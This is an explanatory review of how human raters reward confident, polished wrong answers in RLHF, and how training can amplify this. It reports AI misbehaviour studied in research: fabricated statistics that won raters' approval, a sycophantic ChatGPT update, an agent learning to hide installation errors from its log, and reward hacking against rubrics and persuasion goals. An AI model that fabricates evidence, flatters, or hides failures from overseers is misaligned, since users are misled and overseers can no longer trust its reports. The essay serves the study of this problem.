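# How Persuasive Presentation and Confident Argument Win Raters' Approval for Wrong Answers

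## How raters' approval becomes a training signal

Developers of language models rely on people to judge the models' answers, and they use those judgments both to compare models and to train them. These people, called raters, may score an answer, choose the better of two answers, or mark an answer correct or incorrect. Raters often lack the time or knowledge to check an answer fully, so they judge partly by what they can see at once, such as the tone, length, citations and flow of the argument. A wrong answer that looks good in these ways can win their approval. Training makes a model produce more of what raters approve, so when they approve wrong answers, the model can learn to produce more of them.

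*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Raters had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text on open-access (free-to-read) publishing. The question was whether redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals would improve the publications overall or bring publishers more money. The model wrongly chose more money for publishers. It supported this with what looked like quotations from the text, citing a 2006 study that put the gain from open access at $1.7 billion a year for the British economy and $16 billion for the American one. The rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The paper describes the statistics as fabricated, and they concern national economies, not publishers' income. Before it was trained on raters' approval, the model had picked the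 same wrong answer but argued for it without any numbers.

### From raw text to approved answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce what raters approve. It comes late in a longer training sequence, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in statistical terms in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The process starts with pretraining, in which developers adjust a neural network to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The model gives a text the probability p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) and so on, and pretraining raises that probability for the texts in the collection. The resulting base model has picked up many facts and a great deal of argumentative prose, both sound and unsound. It continues a text without any particular tendency to help whoever wrote it.

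The next stage is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers that people have written to sample requests. This teaches it to follow instructions and adopt a suitable style. But good answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single right answer to copy. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

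Developers collect raters' judgments as scores, say from 1 to 5, or as preference votes, in which a rater picks the better of two answers to the same question. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on many models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, cautioned that political positions change, and suggested checking recent sources. The Ramaphosa answer won the vote. It had the right name, but it was also longer, more courteous and more carefully worded, so nobody can tell from the vote alone which of these qualities won it.

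The verdicts then go into a reward model, a second network that learns to predict approval and stands in for the raters from then on. Developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that yields a single number, the reward r. To fit it to preference votes they commonly use the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, under which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

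P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

When two answers have equal rewards, the probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the probability that a rater prefers it is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. Only differences between rewards matter, since adding a constant to all of them doesn't change any probability. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the observed votes most probable. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is true, so if raters lean towards answers with statistics, the reward model that best fits their votes will, other things equal, give those answers higher rewards.

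In the last stage, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Because reward models are imperfect, a model trained only to maximize the reward can learn to exploit their weaknesses. Developers therefore maximize the average reward minus a penalty, which is τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from that of the instruction-tuned model. The smaller τ is, the further the model can move from the instruction-tuned model to increase its reward.

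Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the votes, a method called direct preference optimization. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production teams usually keep updating the preference data and reward models rather than running the sequence once. Some preferences come from a model judge, a language model that replaces the human rater and may have its own biases.

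Approval is also seldom the only training signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several that the company weighs together for ChatGPT, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. In April 2025 the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Small trials went well, and the users who tried the new version liked it. Days after the release, OpenAI withdrew the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This is one company's account, without published measurements, but it describes a case in which trial users liked a model that had become worse.

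### Correctness, approval and predicted approval

Correctness, human approval and predicted approval are often confused. Correctness is whether the answer is right, human approval is whether a rater judges it favourably, and predicted approval is the number that the reward model assigns. The final stage of RLHF directly optimizes only predicted approval.

Wen and colleagues measured the gap between raters' approval and correctness in programming, where tests can settle whether a program works. Their raters tended to try a program on two or three easy inputs, so in place of a learned reward model the researchers used a simple rule that approved any program that passed the two easiest tests. The rule's verdicts correlated with the human ones at 0.59 (1 would be perfect agreement), nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between two humans. Actual correctness correlated with human approval at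 only 0.49.

Learned reward models also copy human judgment imperfectly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that three reward models from one family agreed with human judgment on 71.0% to 81.2% of held-out comparisons, where guessing would give about half. Human approval itself also varies. The usual method assumes a stable probability that a rater will prefer one answer in a pair over the other, and it treats disagreement among raters as noise around that probability. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) questions this assumption and suggests that shifts in the raters' own state may account for some of the variation.

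A model that exploits the gap between predicted and human approval produces answers with high automatic scores that a person would immediately reject, such as barely readable summaries. A developer who reads a few samples will notice. Reading samples helps much less when a model exploits the gap between human approval and correctness, because the developer is a human rater too. Raters can also fail to approve correct answers. When Wen and colleagues trained a question-answering model on correctness alone, its explanations were generally unconvincing and left raters unsure.

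### Presentation and content

Presentation is how an answer is expressed, including its tone, length, layout, citations and argument. Content is what the answer claims, which makes it right or wrong. The two are hard to separate in practice. A clear explanation helps the reader follow the reasoning and perhaps find the fault in it. Confident or hedged wording informs the reader when the level of confidence is justified. The caveat in the Ramaphosa answer is a matter of tone, but it also makes a true and useful point about how the name might go out of date. Removing the presentation from every answer would therefore remove information as well as persuasion.

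Raters, too, have trouble separating factual accuracy from overall quality. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark specific errors in model outputs while another group gave overall scores. Factual errors lowered the overall score, but far less than a refusal to answer did. As a check, they also included answers that belonged to a different request. These answers were off topic but no less factually accurate, and the instructions told raters to judge factual accuracy in absolute terms. Raters still marked them down for factual errors. Hosking and colleagues suspect that an early impression of overall quality influenced the raters' judgments of specific errors.

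They also found a correlation of 0.68 between quality scores and assertiveness, which is how confidently an answer is worded, regardless of how likely it is to be right. They could not determine the causal direction. Assertive wording may raise scores, or good answers may seem more assertive to people. A correlation between style and approval is therefore weak evidence that raters are making errors, unless a study holds the content fixed or checks which answers were right.

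### False positives and discrimination

If we check which answers are correct, we can measure raters' false positive rate and their discrimination. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters approve. Discrimination is the approval rate for correct answers minus the approval rate for wrong ones. In a hypothetical example, raters judge 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, first in a plain style and then in one of two polished styles.

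| Style | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Approval overall | False positive rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50% | 30% | 40 points |
| Polish that lifts all answers | 85 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 65% | 45% | 40 points |
| Polish that lifts wrong answers only | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 65% | 60% | 10 points |

Both polished styles raise overall approval from 50% to 65%, and anyone who watched only that figure would see the same improvement twice. Both also raise the false positive rate, which matters to a reader who acts on a single answer. (Where raters cast preference votes, the nearest equivalent of a false positive is a vote for a wrong answer over a correct one.)

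The two kinds of polish affect training differently. Many training algorithms reward an answer by how far its approval exceeds the average for the same question. When the answers are plain and half of them are wrong, average approval is 50%, with correct answers 20 points above it and wrong ones 20 points below. Polish that raises approval for all answers moves the average to 65% but leaves these distances at 20 points, so the extra approval cancels out. Polish that raises approval only for wrong answers shrinks the distances to 5 points, which makes the push towards correct answers a quarter as strong.

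Gupta and Joshi (2026) give the general form of this result in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of automatic checkers, the programs or models that grade answers in place of people. Subtracting the group average removes the false positive rate from the signal, and what remains scales with discrimination, which statisticians call Youden's index. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model the effect over time in *Rate or Fate?*. In their model, the share of wrong answers shrinks when discrimination is positive, stays constant when it is zero, and grows when it is negative, that is, when wrong answers win approval more often than correct ones. Their training runs on programming tasks showed the same turning point. On this analysis, a weak but positive signal only slows training.

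The analysis assumes random errors, and the evidence on those is fairly reassuring. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, randomly inverted a checker's verdicts for whole groups of answers at once. At inversion rates up to 20%, the trained model ended on average within one percentage point of a model trained without inversions, though the statistical uncertainty allows for larger losses. At 40%, performance fell substantially.

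Errors caused by presentation are different because the model controls how it presents its answers. Suppose the plain and polished answers in the table are mixed in equal parts, so that a quarter of all answers are wrong and polished. Average approval is then 57.5%, whether polish raises approval of all answers or only of wrong ones. In the first case, a polished wrong answer gets 45% approval, and training still makes it less common, though it discourages plain wrong answers more strongly. The model becomes both more polished and more accurate. In the second case, a polished wrong answer gets 60%, which is above the average, so training makes it more common.

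Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately built such errors into an arithmetic checker. The checker approved correct sums and any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and progress stalled. When the word was "python", the model learned to write what looked like code with an arbitrary number as its output. Gupta and Joshi report that the final model solved 85.6% of problems at the first attempt after training with an accurate checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. The initial rate of false approvals did not predict the damage, since collapse could follow even when that rate was very low. Human raters do not approve answers because of one word, so the sizes of these effects do not carry over to them. The mechanism may still apply wherever a style of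 writing wins approval by itself and the model can learn to produce it.

How much training on human raters' approval favors persuasive wrong answers depends on three things. The first is which features of presentation raise approval of wrong answers, and whether they raise approval of correct answers by as much. The second is whether raters still approve correct answers more often than wrong ones when someone argues well for the wrong one. The third is whether training for approval makes a model's style more persuasive than it was before. Experiments in which people rate a fixed set of answers can address the first two, but only a comparison of the same model before and after training can address the third.

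## Why limited checking rewards presentation

A rater who cannot check an answer has to judge it by other cues. Psychologists were studying such cues well before anyone trained a language model on ratings, and two of them apply directly to written answers: how easy a statement is to process and how confident the speaker seems.

### Ease and confidence as signs of truth

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, tested whether this ease alone makes a statement seem truer. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in colours that are easy to read (blue and red) and others in colours that are harder to read (green, yellow and light blue). Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would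 predict and the easier ones significantly more often. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement easier to process is likely to make it seem truer.

The effect was small, about 0.13 of a standard deviation. Repeating a statement has a larger effect, about half a standard deviation. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists other things that make information easier to process, including legible handwriting, a readable font, a clear recording and a familiar accent. Well-organized prose is probably another, but Reber and Schwarz used single short statements. In a page of argument, clear writing may also help a reader find the mistake.

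Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, called the preference for confident speakers the confidence heuristic. People assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme estimates than his knowledge justified. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. Wake Forest University's early announcement of the work, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), adds that the two advisers predicted the same number of the 24 stocks correctly, and that two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one. Many of them also believed he had made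 more correct predictions.

It isn't clear that more thoughtful raters would be less swayed by confidence. Price and Stone found that students who enjoy effortful thinking leaned more towards the overconfident adviser, whereas *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective people see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) describe research suggesting that some human advisers knowingly overstate their certainty because they expect to benefit. Training can lead a language model to overstate its certainty without any such expectation, since the algorithm reinforces whatever wording won approval.

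### When errors come to light

Confidence can also hurt a speaker's credibility. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), people read the testimony of two witnesses to a car accident. As *The Psychologist* recounts it, these readers first found the confident witness more credible, but found the unconfident one more credible after learning that both had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun, 2008) explains the reversal by arguing that people take confidence as a valid sign that a speaker is right when they have no other information, but once they can compare a speaker's confidence with the speaker's record, they judge by how well the two match.

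*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) showed that which of these patterns appears depends on the cost of finding out how accurate the advice was. The 377 participants guessed people's weights from photographs, with advice from a fictional adviser who was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and either always right or always wrong. Some participants were told for free after each guess how accurate the advice had been, some were never told, and others had to decide before each photograph whether to give up a lottery ticket for that feedback.

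When feedback was free, participants rated the confident but wrong adviser least credible, at 2.39 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.98 for the hesitant wrong adviser. Without feedback, accuracy made no difference. Participants moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards a hesitant one's. When they had to give up a ticket to get feedback, they did so only about 22% of the time, an average of 0.63 times out of five for confident advisers and 1.58 for hesitant ones. Confidence therefore made wrong advice more persuasive and made people less inclined to find out that it was wrong.

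People who rate language models are mostly in the same position as the participants who had no feedback or costly feedback. They judge one answer, move on to another that may come from a different model, and seldom learn whether the first was right.

### A rater who checks a quarter of the answers

To see how this affects approval, suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them correct. The rater fully checks a random quarter of the answers, approving the correct ones and rejecting the wrong ones. The rater judges the rest by impression, approving 60% of them if they are plain and 90% if they are polished, whether or not they are right.

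Suppose 60% of answers are correct and raters check a random quarter of all answers, approving those only if they are correct. They approve unchecked answers 60% of the time if plain and 90% if polished. Overall approval is then 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 60% = 60% if all the answers are plain, and 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 90% = 82.5% if all are polished. Polish also raises the share of wrong answers that win approval from 0.75 × 60% = 45% to 0.75 × 90% = 67.5%, since wrong answers are approved only when unchecked. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% while keeping the answers plain increases approval only to 62.5%.

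In general, let a be accuracy, c the share of answers the rater checks, and p the approval rate for unchecked answers. Then

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × p.

Each extra point of accuracy adds c points of approval, where c is the checking rate, and each extra point of favourable impression adds 1 − c. At c = 0.25, a point of impression adds as much approval as three points of accuracy. At that rate, a model whose plain answers were all correct would win 70% approval, less than the polished model that is wrong 40% of the time. The rater would have to check more than 43% of the answers before the perfect plain model won more approval.

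Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) study a developer who generates N answers and keeps the one that an imperfect checker scores highest. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, they prove that if the checker's scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the developer gets ρ times the improvement that a perfect checker would give. The proportion depends heavily on that assumption. In one of their tests, a checker with a correlation of about 0.5 gave 0.32 of the full improvement, and in another, model judges with a correlation of 0.12 gave 0.74 of it.

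Whether training on these verdicts makes polished wrong answers more common depends on how polish affects checking. The table gives approval rates for three versions of the rater. The last column is the average when half of the answers are polished and 60% of each half is correct.

| Checking rate | Plain, correct | Plain, wrong | Polished, correct | Polished, wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
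| 25% for all answers | 70% | 45% | 92.5% | 67.5% | 71.3% |
| 32% if plain, 13% if polished | 72.8% | 40.8% | 91.3% | 78.3% | 73.1% |
| 25% if plain, 50% if polished | 70% | 45% | 95% | 45% | 67.5% |

In the top row, discrimination is 25 points in either style, and a polished wrong answer falls below the average, so training discourages it. The middle row takes its checking rates from the hesitant and confident advisers of Sah and colleagues. It is only an illustration, because their participants were guessing weights and decided before each photograph whether to buy feedback on the adviser. In this row, polish raises approval of wrong answers by 37.5 points and of correct ones by 18.5, and a polished wrong answer is above the average, so training at first makes it more common. In the bottom row, polish means a clear layout that makes an answer easier to check. The false positive rate stays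 at 45%, and only correct answers gain approval.

Which answers the model can already produce also matters. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealized version of RLHF that multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(βr), where r is the reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. The constant β is the inverse of the penalty τ, so a large β means hard optimization. When β is small, the share q of answers with any given trait changes by about

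β × q × (1 − q) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

For the rater who checks 25% of all answers, with β = 1 and the approval rate as the reward, the share of polished answers starts at 50% and rises by 0.25 × 0.225, or about 5.6 points. The share of correct answers starts at 60% and rises by 0.24 × 0.25, or 6 points. But on a hard question where only 2% of the starting model's answers are right, correctness gains about half a point, while polish still gains 5.6. By this reckoning, on questions the model rarely gets right, training for approval mostly improves presentation.

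Shapira and colleagues stress that optimization amplifies a bias in the reward rather than creating one. The reward also does not have to come from people. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training against a checklist raised completeness while factual correctness fell, according to model judges. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for changing beliefs substantially increased misaligned strategies.

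### What happens when every answer sounds confident

In practice, unlike in the case so far, a rater's impression often carries information about correctness, which is a good reason for raters to use it. Suppose again that 60 of 100 answers are correct, and that 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones sound confident. Then 48 correct and 16 wrong answers sound confident, so a confident answer is right 48 / 64 = 75% of the time. Of the 36 hesitant answers, 12 are right, or 33%. A rater who knows nothing about the subject does better by preferring the confident answers.

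This preference rewards confident wording, so training pushes every answer towards it. Once all 100 answers sound confident, a confident answer is right only 60% of the time, because tone no longer separates right from wrong. A rater who still trusts confident answers at the old rate of 75% overtrusts them by 15 points. The model is no less accurate than before, but the rater has lost the hesitant wording that used to mark about 24 of the 40 wrong answers.

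The 15-point figure applies only if accuracy stays at 60%. If training also raised accuracy to 75%, the rater's trust would match it again, but a confident tone still wouldn't help the rater identify the wrong answers.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general theory of raters with incomplete information. An AI system carries out a task, such as installing software, while the rater sees only part of what happens, such as a log. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and rates the system's behaviour by its expected value under that belief. The paper calls the true average value of the behaviour J and its average value as it appears to the rater J_obs. It proves that RLHF that doesn't account for what the rater cannot see favours the system with the highest J_obs, even with unlimited feedback.

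The difference between appearance and truth has two parts. E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the system, and E⁻ is the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. For any system,

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

If RLHF favours a system other than the best one, the favoured system looks at least as good but is worse, so its J_obs − J is larger. That can only happen if E⁺ is higher, E⁻ is lower, or both are true. For example, if the best system is worth 10 but looks like 8, and the favoured one is worth 7 but looks like 9, the rater underestimates the first by 2 and overestimates the second by 2.

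Lang and colleagues call the rise in overestimation deceptive inflation. In their example, a system must install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on graphics cards. It can add a command that discards error messages. When the log contains no message about CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the installation failed with its errors hidden or the system never attempted it. If the rater thinks hidden errors are unlikely enough, the system learns to hide errors.

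In the other distortion, overjustification, the system reduces the rater's underestimation of its work in a way that does more harm than good. In one example, the system has to install NumPy, a Python library. By default, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log, so a suspicious rater may assume the system skipped it. The system can turn on detailed logging to prove it did the work, but the rater would rather not read a long log. If the rater is suspicious enough, the system learns to produce the long log anyway. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the coming week.

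Both distortions have counterparts in written answers. The fabricated statistics that Wen and colleagues observed resemble deceptive inflation, and a correct answer padded with needless evidence to reassure the rater resembles overjustification. The match is loose because Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater sees depends only on what happened. They leave out systems that tell the rater what happened, and a written answer consists entirely of what the system tells the rater. Their theory shows what follows when a rater lacks information, even one who reasons carefully about the gap, but it does not cover a rater misled by a bad argument.

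A developer could try to correct for a rater's blind spots by working out what the rater believes the system did and treating the feedback as a rating of that behaviour. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters whose beliefs the training algorithm knew. The algorithm found the best behaviour in three of four cases, though they say one of these successes was luck. In the fourth, the ratings did not contain enough information to separate good behaviour from bad. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the same idea.

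### Where these arguments fail

All of this assumes that raters don't change. Lang and colleagues prove that if the rater knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly about it, J_obs equals J and both distortions disappear. Even a rater who saw nothing could then rate the system correctly on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but partial learning is possible. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught people to associate easily processed statements with falsehood, and found the usual link to truth easier to reverse when the ease came from colour contrast than when it came from repetition. Such learning needs feedback, which raters rarely get. A rater who learns that confident answers are now right 60% of the time no longer overtrusts them, but can no longer use tone to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Previously, 80% of correct answers sounded confident,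 against 40% of wrong ones, and that gap has disappeared.

Penalties for exposed errors change the incentives more. Suppose the model earns one point for approval and loses k points when a rater checks an answer and finds it wrong. The return on correctness then rises from c, the checking rate, to c × (1 + k). At a checking rate of 25%, a penalty of 3 raises the gain from ten more correct answers in a hundred from 2.5 points to 10. The penalty can also apply only to polished errors, much as the confident witness lost credibility. Polish raises average approval of wrong answers from 45% to 67.5%, so an extra penalty of at least 0.9 points on the quarter that raters check removes the gain. Correct answers still benefit from polish, which then becomes a sign of quality. An ordinary preference vote can't impose such a penalty, because an answer with an exposed error only loses the vote.

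Polish would also be a reliable sign of correctness if it were worth the effort only for correct answers. A worked solution that a rater can follow line by line may come close to meeting this condition, since the rater could notice an error at any line. Confident wording doesn't meet it, because a language model can write "certainly" as easily before a false statement as before a true one.

The RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages confident wording more in wrong answers than in correct ones if the starting model already words correct answers more confidently. Suppose again that the starting model words 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones confidently, and that confident wording raises approval by 22.5 points whether or not the answer is right. Under the formula from Shapira and colleagues with β = 10, training raises those shares to about 97% and 86%. If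 accuracy stays at 60%, a confident answer is then right 63% of the time, down from 75%.

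## Experiments that vary how confident an answer sounds

The calculations so far assumed that confident wording raises approval whether or not an answer is right. Researchers can test this by rewording an answer and comparing how people judge the versions.

### Hidden instructions about tone

After their work on quality scores, Hosking and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they varied the tone of the answers. They asked five language models to summarize news articles, write product descriptions, and explain how to do things such as make sloe gin. Each model answered with no added instruction and with each of four instructions that the raters never saw. One was to answer authoritatively and persuasively, as if the model knew the topic very well. Another was to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. The other two were to use short, simple words and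 to use complex, technical language.

This produced 1,500 answers, and crowdworkers made 7,200 annotations on them, including quality checks. As in the earlier work, one group scored quality and another marked errors. This time, a third group rated how assertive and complex each answer was. Changing an answer's tone might also change how many errors it actually contained, so the researchers checked 300 examples of each error type themselves.

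The table shows how many answers contained a factual error according to the raters and according to the researchers, leaving out refusals. The last column is the smallest share of the faulty answers that the raters could have missed, assuming that every answer the raters flagged was faulty and that the researchers' sample represents the rest.

| Instruction | Raters found errors in | Researchers found errors in | Raters missed at least |
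|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 80% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 76% |

Raters flagged cautious answers as faulty three times as often as assertive ones, although Hosking and colleagues found about half as many faulty answers among the cautious ones. The researchers noted that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Raters also judged that 8.5% of cautious answers and 2.6% of assertive ones misrepresented the request, while the researchers found this fault in 14.6% of cautious answers and 19.3% of assertive ones.

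These raters were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and the median pay of over £13 an hour implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair, during which they had to check both answers for seven kinds of error.

Complex language hid factual errors less than assertive language did. Raters flagged about as many errors in complex answers as in simple ones, and the researchers found fewer in the complex ones. Complex language did hide repetition, which the researchers found in 15.2% of complex answers and the raters in 3.2%. Quality scores had a correlation of 0.53 with complexity and 0.68 with assertiveness, so raters may like technical language without it misleading them much about the facts.

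### Weak points in the design

The researchers who supplied the reference verdicts were also testing the hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. Their sample was also small: the percentages match 12 faulty answers out of 59 with no instruction, 6 out of 48 with the cautious instruction and 14 out of 57 with the assertive one. With so few answers, chance could explain why the assertive answers contained more errors than the cautious ones, but it is unlikely to explain why raters found errors in 2.2% of assertive answers when the researchers found them in 24.6%. The researchers may have been stricter, but that would not explain why the share of answers in which raters found errors fell from 7.1% to 2.2% as the tone became more assertive.

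The cautious instruction also raised the share of answers that raters marked as refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out because raters found them hard to judge, and they report that including them does not significantly change the conclusions. But the models may have refused the harder requests, which would make the remaining cautious answers look more accurate than they would be on the full set of requests.

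The assertiveness rating also covered persuasiveness, because the form asked raters, "How assertive and persuasive is the response?" Good answers are usually persuasive, which is another reason to give the 0.68 correlation less weight than the effect of the hidden instructions.

Hosking and colleagues also compared models to see whether RLHF makes answers more assertive. At the same quality score, answers from Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, were more assertive than those from Cohere's Command 52B. The researchers call this comparison preliminary, and it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the models differ in size, developer and training data, and Cohere had also tuned Command on preference scores. Command 52B had the highest average quality of the five models, which shows that a model can score well without sounding very assertive.

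### Doubt that carries no information

Hosking and colleagues changed whole answers, so tone, length and content varied together. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) changed only the opening words. They gave 404 American crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most of the crowdworkers also saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose four questions it had answered correctly and four it had answered incorrectly.

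A group of 104 people saw answers without hedges. For another 92, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for another 94, half opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The remaining 114 saw no answers from the system. Everyone could search the internet. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so people could not use a hedge to judge whether an answer was right.

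People who saw only plain answers gave the same answer as the system 80.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% in the first-person group and 77.6% in the impersonal group. Only the first-person group's difference from plain answers was statistically significant. People's own accuracy was 63.9% with plain answers, 72.8% in the first-person group and 67.9% in the impersonal group. People who never saw the system's answers were the most accurate, at 74.2%.

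Kim and colleagues also analyzed correct and wrong answers separately, though they had not planned this in advance. In the table below, people accept an answer if their own final answer matches it.

| Group and wording | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 points |
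| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 points |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 points |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 points |

A first-person hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 8.4 points and of correct answers by 3.0. An impersonal hedge lowered them by 15.2 and 11.7 points. With both hedges, people got slightly better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, even though the hedges were assigned at random. This is probably because hedges made people check. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of plain ones. Sah and colleagues found the reverse with confident advisers, who made people less willing to pay for feedback.

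Hedging may also have affected how people treated the unhedged answers that appeared alongside it. The group shown first-person hedges accepted 56.4% of unhedged wrong answers, compared with 67.0% in the group that saw no hedges. The first-person group was also the least willing to use the system again, scoring 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for plain answers and 3.36 for impersonal hedges. Training a model on people's willingness to return would therefore discourage the wording that helped them most.

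Kim and colleagues warn that first-person wording may strengthen expressions of confidence as much as expressions of doubt. They cite *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which tested such phrases in a simulated trivia game. It is also unusual for a system to answer half of its medical questions wrong, and people might treat questions about their own symptoms differently.

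### Doubt that matches the model's confidence

A hedge can help in a second way if it appears mainly on wrong answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 participants, who judged 40 answers each. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers picked questions of varied difficulty, and the models got between 50% and 63% right. Participants read each answer with the model's explanation and estimated the probability that it was right.

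Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones using AUC, the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting. The 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

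The other 179 participants read responses worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, with a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and responses without an explanation had about nine.

People's estimates that an answer was correct fell with each step down in stated confidence and rose with each step up in explanation length. But longer explanations didn't help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. The AUC, which measures that ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which the researchers' analysis treats as moderate evidence of no effect. The researchers don't report the rise in trust separately for correct and wrong answers. But if longer explanations had raised trust only in correct answers, the AUC would have gone up, so trust in wrong answers must have risen too.

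Some of the drop in trust after "I am not sure" may come from bad reasoning in the model's explanations. The researchers asked the model to explain why it wasn't sure, and it invented reasons. In one question, a cart hits a second cart and sticks to it, and the correct answer was that both then have the same velocity. The long uncertain version suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, and the short one ended by calling a different option correct. The versions with no explanation don't have this problem.

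Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. In the experiment, each question appeared about equally often with each degree of doubt, although UC Irvine (2025), announcing the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, described the hedges as linked to that confidence. The researchers matched the two afterwards by keeping only the judgments in which the wording happened to fit. With matched wording, AUC rose to 0.69 for GPT-3.5, 0.65 for PaLM 2 and 0.69 for GPT-4o. These figures are somewhat high because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results. Averaged over all cut-offs, AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65, still above the 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

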